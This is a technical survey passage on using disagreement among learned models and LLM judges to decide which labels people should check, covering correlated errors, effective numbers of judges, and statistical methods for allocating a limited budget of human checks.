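Goldman and Zhou (2000), in *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Unlabeled Data*, trained two different learning algorithms on the full set of features. In their co-training method, each algorithm's classifier labels examples for the other. The method requires only that each classifier divide the examples into groups and treat all the examples in a group alike, as a decision tree does with its leaves.

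Wang and Zhou's 2017 analysis covers both this method and ordinary co-training. They show that co-training can improve two classifiers if they disagree enough at the start, whether the difference comes from the views or from the algorithms. One classifier can improve the other only by correcting its mistakes, which requires the two to disagree on those examples. Without any disagreement, each classifier would learn only from its own predictions.

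For querying a person to work, the models' disagreements also have to reveal their errors. α-expansion would guarantee this, but the condition fails if two algorithms use the same features and could both produce the same imperfect rule, just as it fails for identical views. In practice the algorithms may never both choose that rule, but this depends on how they learn, and the data can't guarantee it. A second algorithm also can't supply information missing from the features, such as where an ambiguous "Neural Nets" link leads.

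*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which grade text against written criteria faster and more cheaply. When three language models judged 84 cases that one decision model had confidently got wrong, they repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Some of these errors may be disputable, because several people had rated 72 of the cases and were unanimous on only five of them.

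### Asking people where reward models disagree

Query-by-committee also relies on disagreement among models that see the same features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this idea to teaching a program what people want. Their program learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots without seeing the score. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better behavior. A neural network called a reward model learned from these choices to predict how good each moment of behavior was, and the program learned to maximize the predicted reward.

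If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A difference of 1 in the totals gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the human comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would be a strong candidate, unlike a pair with three predictions of 0.5, which has the same average but which all three models rate as about equally good clips. A pair with three predictions of 0.95 would also be unlikely to be chosen, even if all three models were wrong.

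Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with choosing pairs at random. A computer answered the questions using the true score, giving 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. Human error can't explain this, because the answers contained no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and suggest choosing questions by how useful the answer is expected to be.

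A clearer problem appeared when all the labels were collected at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the goal, because the program's behavior later changed. In Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

Later experiments also gave mixed results. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) found that reward models differing only in their random starting values were diverse enough. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested the approach with six people, each of whom made 100 comparisons in a maze task. The program then trained on 15 of the available comparisons. Choosing these by disagreement worked slightly worse than choosing at random when they came from one person's comparisons, but slightly better when they came from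 all 600. The paper's explanation is that careful selection matters more when there is more to choose from. The differences were small, so this test only weakly supports either method.

With language models, developers often use agreement instead to decide which labels they can accept without asking a person. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a common method in which several language models judge which of two responses is better, and the developer keeps the example for training only if enough judges agree. As in co-testing, nobody checks the cases on which all the judges agree, so the method's reliability depends on how often they make the same mistake.

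### Separating shared errors from chance agreement

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions. Researchers use several measures to separate this agreement from a tendency to make the same mistakes.

The simplest measure is error correlation. Each model gets a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, and the error correlation is the ordinary correlation between two models' scores. If the models' errors are independent, the correlation is zero, regardless of their accuracy.

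Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, look only at questions that two models both get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. With k options, two models that pick wrong answers at random would match with probability 1/(k − 1).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It is

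κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that the models agree if each picks an answer according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer. The first term covers agreement on correct answers and the second covers agreement on wrong ones. A κ of zero means that the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

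Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and both are wrong on 12. To keep the calculation simple, each model puts all its probability on one answer. The measures then depend on how many of the 12 wrong answers match:

| Same wrong answer | Error correlation | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On all 12 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.54 |
| On 4 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.31 |
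| On none | 0.50 | 0% | 0.19 |

Error correlation is the same in every row, but the number of shared errors falls from 12 to zero. When the models give different wrong answers, the question is a contention point, so a program that asks about disagreements could still send it to a person. Error correlation doesn't distinguish these cases from those where the models give the same wrong answer. This limitation doesn't matter on tasks with only two possible answers, because two wrong answers always match.

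None of these measures fully accounts for tempting wrong answers. Two people who had studied separately might both fall for the same trick question. The cause of a shared error matters for explaining why models agree, but not for finding their errors, because the error is equally hard to detect whether it comes from similar training or a misleading question.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

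Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (13% expected by chance) and 60% of the time on the second (33% expected by chance).

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, but their accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, sharing a company raised this agreement by about two percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, it rose by about 13 points. Some pairs with no known connection agreed almost every time. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer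 on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

Goel and colleagues also tested what happens when one model judges or teaches another. They found that nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In a separate experiment, stronger models trained on weaker models' labels improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar. This fits Wang and Zhou's account of co-training, in which one classifier can help another only if it has learned something different.

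Error correlation also gives a rough estimate of how much evidence a group of models provides. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding similar models eventually stops helping. The formula describes how much a group's average error rate varies, but as Hossain and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

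Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

Kohli also tested whether difficult items could explain the correlation. He shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Items that divide people therefore explain only a small part of the original correlation. The test can't rule out an explanation based on items that are easy for people but difficult for all the models.

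Hossain and colleagues tested newer models as judges on a task with two possible answers, using 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were less accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of only 0.20.

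Wrong reference labels could exaggerate the correlation between the errors of the most accurate models. Suppose two models make independent mistakes on 5% of cases, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. The models would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33, because both would usually be marked wrong where the reference label was wrong. For models that are wrong on a third of cases, the same bad labels would produce a correlation of less than 0.02. Hossain and colleagues deliberately changed up to 10% of the labels and found little effect, but they tested this on the less accurate open-weight judges.

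Correlations vary widely in other studies. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations from 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on 500 calculation problems, and concluded that combining models could still be useful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models that made 568 forecasts. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from other research, so they may not be directly comparable. Forecasts are also a special case because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

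### Why a weaker judge disagrees more often

Models of different ability tend to make less similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the most advanced judges and the open-weight ones. But a weaker model also disagrees with the stronger one much more often, so it isn't necessarily a better second view.

The next table shows estimates of what happens when a judge with 92% accuracy is paired with a second judge that has either 92% or 66% accuracy. It uses rounded averages from Hossain and colleagues' results.

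| Second judge | Both wrong | Only the first judge wrong | Only the second judge wrong | Total disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 30.4% | 34.8% |

The weaker judge exposes more of the first judge's errors, 4.4 of the 8 percentage points instead of 3.2. But a person would have to examine more than five times as many disagreements, and about seven in eight would be the weaker judge's own mistakes. Link text caused the same problem on the course pages. To make a good view, a second model therefore needs to be accurate as well as have a low correlation with the first.

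### A vote needs a majority, but a question needs one dissenter

Adding more models helps a majority vote less than it helps a program that asks a person for labels where the models disagree. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models. When several of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. So at least one model had the correct answer on about nine in ten of the questions the vote got wrong, and a program could have detected the disagreement and asked a person.

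Kohli's results show a similar pattern. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and wrong on 29 of those. The majority vote was wrong on about 280 items in all, so roughly nine in ten of its errors were among the 681 items where the judges disagreed. But finding those errors would mean checking all 681.

The 29 unanimous errors are also far more than independent judges would make. Kohli estimates that independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, but he observed 9.1%. All nine judges were wrong on another 22 items but did not all choose the same answer. Those items are contention points, so a person could correct them.

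Pairwise correlations can't show how often all the models in a group are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two make independent errors, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, the three are never all wrong together. But if either exactly one or all three are wrong on each question, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

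In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, but Chen estimates that it is 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted one. No method that picks one of the models' answers can solve these problems. If the models' wrong answers differ, though, the program can detect the disagreement and ask a person, who could still solve the problem.

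### Repeated answers, different models and different evidence

The easiest way to get several opinions is to ask one model the same question several times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with 15 models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models to about 1.7.

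Repeated answers vary independently around the model's average answer to each question. Averaging them reduces this variation, but it can't correct the average itself. If a model's estimates are usually ten times too high, asking again will mostly produce more estimates that are too high. Disagreement among repeated answers can show that the model is unsure, but consistent answers don't show that it is right.

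*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found similarly strong correlations when one language model judged the same responses repeatedly. The correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 family and from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Changing the instructions doesn't help much either. Kohli tried different wording, a different order of labels and more random answers, and the effective number of judges stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from using two styles of prompt on RewardBench. They also trained the same model twice with different random seeds, which made the errors differ, but less than switching to another model did. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39,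 compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Different models are thus better substitutes for views than repeated answers are, but using models from different companies is not enough, because they can still be similar. In Kohli's study, the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

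All these studies gave every model the same question, whereas co-testing normally uses the same learning algorithm on different information. By this standard, two copies of one language model, one reading only a web page and the other only the links to it, are closer to two views than two companies' models that both read the page and the links. To check a claim about a company's sales, for example, one copy could read the company's accounts and the other its customers' purchase records.

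Each copy would need enough information to answer the question, and many questions don't have two separate bodies of evidence. The copies would also share any false beliefs they had learned in training. If misleading evidence caused each copy to err on 10% of cases, independently of the other, both would be wrong on 1%. If a false belief also led both to the same wrong answer on another 3% of cases, whatever the evidence, both would be wrong on about 4%. Using different models as well as different evidence could reduce this, but only if the models didn't share the false belief.

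The experiments with page text and link text, and with forward and backward extraction rules, support giving each view different evidence, but they used small classifiers trained only on the task's own data. A language model applies much more prior knowledge to both views. None of the language model studies measured the error correlation between copies given different evidence. It could be close to zero, as for independent views, or closer to the 0.9 found for repeated answers.

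## How should a small budget of human checks be divided?

Having people check the items on which AI models disagree is a good way to correct mistakes, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are. The same budget should be divided differently for each goal, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two models have each given 10,000 items a yes-or-no label, and a company plans to use the first model's labels. The models disagree on 1,000 items, and the first model is wrong on half of them. They agree on the other 9,000, and 2% of those labels are wrong. The first model has therefore made 680 mistakes, with 500 on disputed items and 180 shared errors on the rest. The company knows only which items are disputed, and it can pay for 300 human checks, which we assume for now always give the correct label.

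### Correcting errors and counting them

If the goal is to correct labels, every check should go to a disputed item. One in two checks of disputed items finds an error, compared with one in 50 checks of agreed items. The 300 checks would correct about 150 labels among the disputed items or about six among the agreed ones. Once the company has checked all 1,000 disputed items, each further correction takes 50 checks on average.

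To estimate the overall error rate, the company needs a random sample from each group. It then combines the two groups' error rates in proportion to their sizes. Because the agreed group is nine times larger, a mistake of one percentage point in its estimated rate shifts the overall estimate by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the disputed group. On the other hand, the outcome of a check varies more among disputed items. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, balances size against variation to give the estimate with the smallest variance:

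n_h = n · N_h S_h / (sum of N_k S_k over all groups k), where S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h))

Here n is the total number of checks. Group h has N_h items and an error rate of p_h, and it gets n_h of the checks. S_h is 0.5 for the disputed items and 0.14 for the agreed ones, so N_h S_h is 500 and 1,260 respectively. The agreed items therefore get 1,260/1,760 of the checks, or 72%.

The table compares this division with others. The true error rate is 6.8%, and the standard error is the typical distance between the estimated error rate and the true one.

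| Disputed items checked | Agreed items checked | Labels corrected, on average | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 | 150 | No estimate |
| 250 | 50 | 126 | 1.8 points |
| 150 | 150 | 78 | 1.1 points |
| 85 | 215 | 47 | 1.0 points |
| 30 | 270 | 20 | 1.2 points |

The fourth row is Neyman's division, and the last divides the checks in proportion to group size. An even split is almost as precise as Neyman's and corrects about 31 more labels, so a company that wants both precision and corrections loses little by choosing it.

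Neyman's formula also requires the error rates that the company is trying to find. A small pilot sample can provide rough values, but if it happens to contain no errors among the agreed items, S_h for those items is set to zero and the formula assigns all the remaining checks to the disputes.

### What a clean sample proves

The company learns nothing about the 180 shared errors by checking disputed items. Even if it checked all 1,000 disputes, it would get the same results whether the agreed items contained no errors or 1,800.

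To estimate the number of shared errors from the disagreement rate, we would have to assume that the models' errors are independent. If we also assumed that the models were equally accurate, we would estimate about 28 shared errors here, far fewer than the actual 180.

Estimating the error rate from a random sample of agreed items requires no such assumption. Suppose a person checks n of these items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. As in the earlier threshold example, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

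| Agreed items checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Errors that could remain among 9,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 520 |
| 100 | 3% | 270 |
| 300 | 1% | 90 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

A small spot check can give false reassurance. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no errors. When a sample of n items contains no errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Finding one error raises that limit to about 4.7/n.

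### Counting selectively checked items fairly

A company that follows Neyman's division will find errors in about 47 of its 300 checks, or 15.6%, which is more than twice the true rate because disputed items are overrepresented. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the estimate by counting each error found as 1/π errors, where π is the probability that the company would check that item.

In the example, the chance π that an item is checked is 8.5% for a disputed item and about 2.4% for an agreed one. Each error found is weighted by 1/π, so it counts as 11.8 errors if the item is disputed and 41.9 if it is agreed. On average, the checks find 42.5 errors among disputed items and 4.3 among agreed ones. The expected estimate is therefore 42.5 × 11.8 + 4.3 × 41.9, or about 680, which matches the true number of errors.

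The estimate is right on average only if every item has some chance of being checked, and it is unreliable if that chance is tiny. Suppose the company checks only nine of the 9,000 agreed items, so each error it finds there counts as 1,000. About 83% of the time, the nine checks find nothing and the company estimates that there are no shared errors. Otherwise it estimates at least 1,000. The average estimate is still 180.

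Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used the same weights to train classifiers. Their program processes one example at a time, requests its label with some probability p, and weights each labeled example by 1/p in training. With enough data, even noisy data, the program converges on the best classifier in its class, as long as p never falls below a fixed minimum. The general bound on the number of labels is 2/p² times that of passive learning, with p at its minimum, so a minimum of 10% allows up to 200 times as many labels.

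Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a rule that needs no minimum. It sets p to the largest difference in loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) between any two hypotheses still under consideration. If p is zero for an example, its label can't help choose between them. Co-testing compares only one classifier per view and sets p to zero wherever they agree, so neither guarantee applies to co-testing. Wang and Zhou's variant also samples examples where the views agree, so every example has a chance of being labeled.

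### Different items for learning and for testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, applied weighting to measuring a finished model's performance with few labels. Suppose the tester will label M of N items, and chooses the m-th with probability q from those that remain. Its loss then gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When M is much smaller than N, an item that was twice as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of about 1/2.

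The best items to label for testing a model differ from the best ones for training it. An item whose label is nearly random teaches the model little, but testing can't neglect such items because the model's losses on them are part of its performance. Kossen and colleagues show that test items should ideally be chosen with probability proportional to their expected loss.

The model under test may predict its own losses poorly. In one experiment with a neural network trained on 250 clothing images, choosing which images to label by the network's own uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random. Choosing with the help of a random forest, a very different kind of classifier, worked best of the methods tried. Kossen and colleagues explain that a second model can help by making different predictions, even if it isn't more accurate, because it then exposes confident mistakes. A second view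 helps co-testing in the same way. In larger image experiments that used several additional networks to guide the choice, the method needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's predictions to estimate quantities such as a politician's approval rating. Their estimate is the average, over all items, of

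f(x) + (y − f(x)) · ξ/π(x),

where f(x) is the prediction, y is the true value, π(x) is the probability of collecting it, and ξ is 1 if the researcher collected it and 0 otherwise. The predictions supply a first guess, and the weighted corrections remove its bias. The variance is smallest when π(x) is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error.

We can apply this rule to the company's error rate by predicting that every label is right. The expected squared error in each group is then that group's error rate, so a disputed item should be √(0.5/0.02) = 5 times as likely to be checked as an agreed one. This sends 64% of the checks to agreed items, compared with 72% under Neyman's method. Neyman's method fixes the number of checks in each group, while this one decides at random, separately for each item, whether to check it. The number of checks therefore varies, which adds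 the most uncertainty in the disputed group, where errors are common, so that group needs more checks. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) develops the method for a fixed number of labels.

In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès report that their method needed more than 80% fewer labels than classical methods. But the classical methods didn't use predictions, so a researcher who used predictions and chose which items to label at random would still get part of this reduction.

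They also warn that a model's reported uncertainty may be almost zero on items it gets badly wrong. They therefore mix the targeted rule with uniform random sampling, by default in equal parts when data arrive one item at a time. If the company used half its checks on disputed items and half on a random sample of all items, it would check about 165 disputed items and 135 agreed ones, close to the even split in the table.

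Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show why it matters to mix enough random sampling into targeted sampling. In an experiment with survey data from after a US election, they deliberately trained the predictive model on a small data set, which made its uncertainty scores poor. Targeted sampling then gave noisier estimates than random sampling. Their method estimates the best blend of the two and guards against errors in that estimate by planning for the worst case within a set range. With a large sample and a good enough estimate of the best blend, the result is never worse than using either kind of sampling alone.

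### Sending disagreements between models to people

Many projects that use AI models as labelers follow a simpler policy of accepting a label when the models agree and sending the rest to people. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, tested this on systematic reviews, in which researchers sort thousands of abstracts to find studies relevant to a question. Three language models judged each abstract, and the workflow accepted only unanimous decisions. The table compares the results with human decisions for two data sets of their own and four from earlier research. The last two columns cover only the unanimous abstracts.

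| Data set | Abstracts | Accepted without a person | Wrong among those accepted | Relevant abstracts wrongly excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bannach-Brown | 200 | 79% | 4% | 3% |
| Meijboom | 132 | 57% | 19% | 0% |
| Menon | 173 | 61% | 4% | 15% |
| Measles | 1,998 | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| Own data, human consensus | 471 | 85% | 1% | 2% |
| Own data, at least one human rating | 2,499 | 82% | 2% | 1% |

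The policy saves a lot of work, but its reliability varies greatly. The last column matters most for a review because a wrongly excluded study is lost, whereas someone will later read the full text of a wrongly included one. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues report that requiring three models to agree performed significantly better than taking a majority vote. When all three agree, a majority vote gives the same label, so the whole improvement comes from leaving out the disputed abstracts, which the majority vote had to decide. As a useful safeguard in their workflow, people first screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts, and the team abandons automatic screening if the models do badly on that sample.

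Checking only disagreements would be riskier with weaker models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two language models found 67.5% and 80% of the relevant abstracts. Both would miss 6.5% of them if their misses were independent, and 20% if the misses overlapped as much as possible. People in that review checked both disagreements and low-confidence cases.

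In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) used two pairs of models to transcribe French medical directories from the late nineteenth century. When the models in a pair agreed on a field, such as a doctor's address, the system accepted it. Otherwise the person assigned to that pair decided. A final reviewer then settled any differences between the two pairs' results. On a test page with about 380 fields, the two people made 70 and 100 corrections and the reviewer made 16. The final transcription had a word error rate of 0.3%. Agreement between models settled more than 85% of the 13,595 fields in the full set.

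Yi multiplies the word error rates of two models, 8.7% and 4.4%, and concludes that at most 0.4% of the fields they agree on should be wrong. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the errors had the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on a different task, both models would be wrong on about 2.6% of fields. Some of these errors would be noticed, because two wrong transcriptions often differ. Yi also proposes having people check a random sample of agreed fields, which would test the assumption directly.

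Other projects check the agreed items less thoroughly. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a paper on international accounting standards, three language models labeled 20,000 items, and people reviewed the 8,839 on which the models differed. The other 11,161 became training data without human review, so any errors the three models shared would carry over to the trained model.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026) used two language models to mark errors in step-by-step reasoning about audio, and two people independently reviewed a random sample of 200 cases on which the models agreed. The paper treats the models' agreement as reliable because the two people matched each other on more than 95% of the error positions. But estimating the accuracy of the agreed labels requires knowing how often the people contradicted the models. If they had found no contradictions in the 200 cases, the upper bound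 on the error rate would have been about 1.5%.

Escalation can also waste checks when one model is much better than the other. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed 69 benchmark items on which a judge called JEV disagreed with GPT-6. They sided with GPT-6 on 57, with JEV on one, and couldn't decide on 11. Someone using GPT-6's labels would have corrected one label with 69 checks.

### Can people judge the disputed items?

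Wang and Zhou's noiseless theorem assumes that the person always gives the correct label, and their noisy version still needs labels that are right more often than wrong. But the items on which views disagree may be the ones that people find hardest to label. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), language models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators disagreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with trained coders and crowd workers, and found that when a model disagreed with a person, the people often disagreed with each other too.

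The difficulty grows when models outperform the people checking them. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested models on 800 abstracts from medical reviews. The best model found every relevant abstract, while the best human result was 77.5% of them. *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car descriptions, audited one set of disagreements between people and a language model and found mostly human mistakes.

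A check improves the labels only if the person is more accurate than the model on that item. If the person is right with probability q and the model with probability r, each check adds q − r correct labels on average. In the company's example, r is 50% on the disputed items, so 300 checks by a person who is right 70% of the time would add 60 correct labels, compared with 150 if the person were always right.

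*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, provides the best evidence that people can still help. An AI system and paid raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The system judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched the most common one. This measures disagreement within one model, so the study tests a method similar to sending questions to people when different models disagree.

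| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with the lowest AI confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with raters deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The raters found the low-confidence sentences harder, but the AI system's accuracy fell much further on them. People can therefore be worse judges than the system overall and still be the right ones to ask about selected items. However, it took roughly 1,500 ratings of the 280 sentences, an average of 5.5 each, to produce about 30 more correct labels.

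Escalation can also leave many mistakes uncorrected. By these figures, the AI system made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Raters wouldn't have seen those sentences, so even perfect raters would have corrected less than half of the mistakes.

### Making the checks more reliable

Jain and colleagues tried several ways of helping the raters. When the system showed them its search results and quotations from sources, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When it also gave its reasoning and verdict, the raters too often followed it when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk, that a persuasive explanation may lead people to always defer to the AI.

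With a majority vote among raters who saw only the evidence, the combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and experienced raters could take part again. In a still later round, unassisted raters had improved enough to bring the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the system's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

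Projects that send disagreements to a human checker differ in how much they show the checker. *IFRS Compliance Verification* hid the models' labels. Yi argues that showing two conflicting answers makes the checker less likely to be swayed by either one. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people first judged disputed items independently, then discussed their differences while looking at the models' answers and the original labels. In such a discussion, two people who disagree could easily settle on the answer the models gave.

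Some disagreements come from vague instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that clarifying a vague set of rules substantially reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. A few early checks may therefore be more useful for testing the rules than for correcting labels. Other items have no clear answer under any rules, and a checker should be able to say so. On nine disputed items, the benchmark's own label favored JEV over GPT-6, and the human reviewers were undecided on seven of them.

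Unreliable checkers distort the count of shared errors more than they distort corrections. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on every item in the company's example. That person would report errors on 11.6% of the agreed items (2% × 90% + 98% × 10%), nearly six times the true rate of 2%. Most of the reported errors would be false alarms. The company could subtract the false alarms if it knew the person's accuracy exactly. But if the person were really 91% accurate and the company assumed 90%, the corrected estimate would be 0.8% instead of 2%.

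Second opinions are a better remedy, and only the reported errors need them. In Neyman's division, the person checks 215 agreed items and reports about 25 errors, of which about four are real. If a second person with the same accuracy checks those 25, the two will agree on about six errors, more than half of them real. Getting a third opinion on these would add only about six checks. This works as long as the people don't share misconceptions.

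Second opinions on reported errors can't catch the errors that the first checker missed. If a checker finds no errors in a sample of n items, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n if the checker notices every error, but about 3.9/n if they notice only 77.5%. One way to measure how many errors checkers miss is to plant known ones. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical texts, experts made the final decision on 834 sections. Most were included because annotators had disagreed or GPT-5 had found an error that the annotators hadn't. Another 35 contained planted errors that all the annotators and GPT-5 had missed. If those errors had been real, checking only disagreements would have missed all of them.
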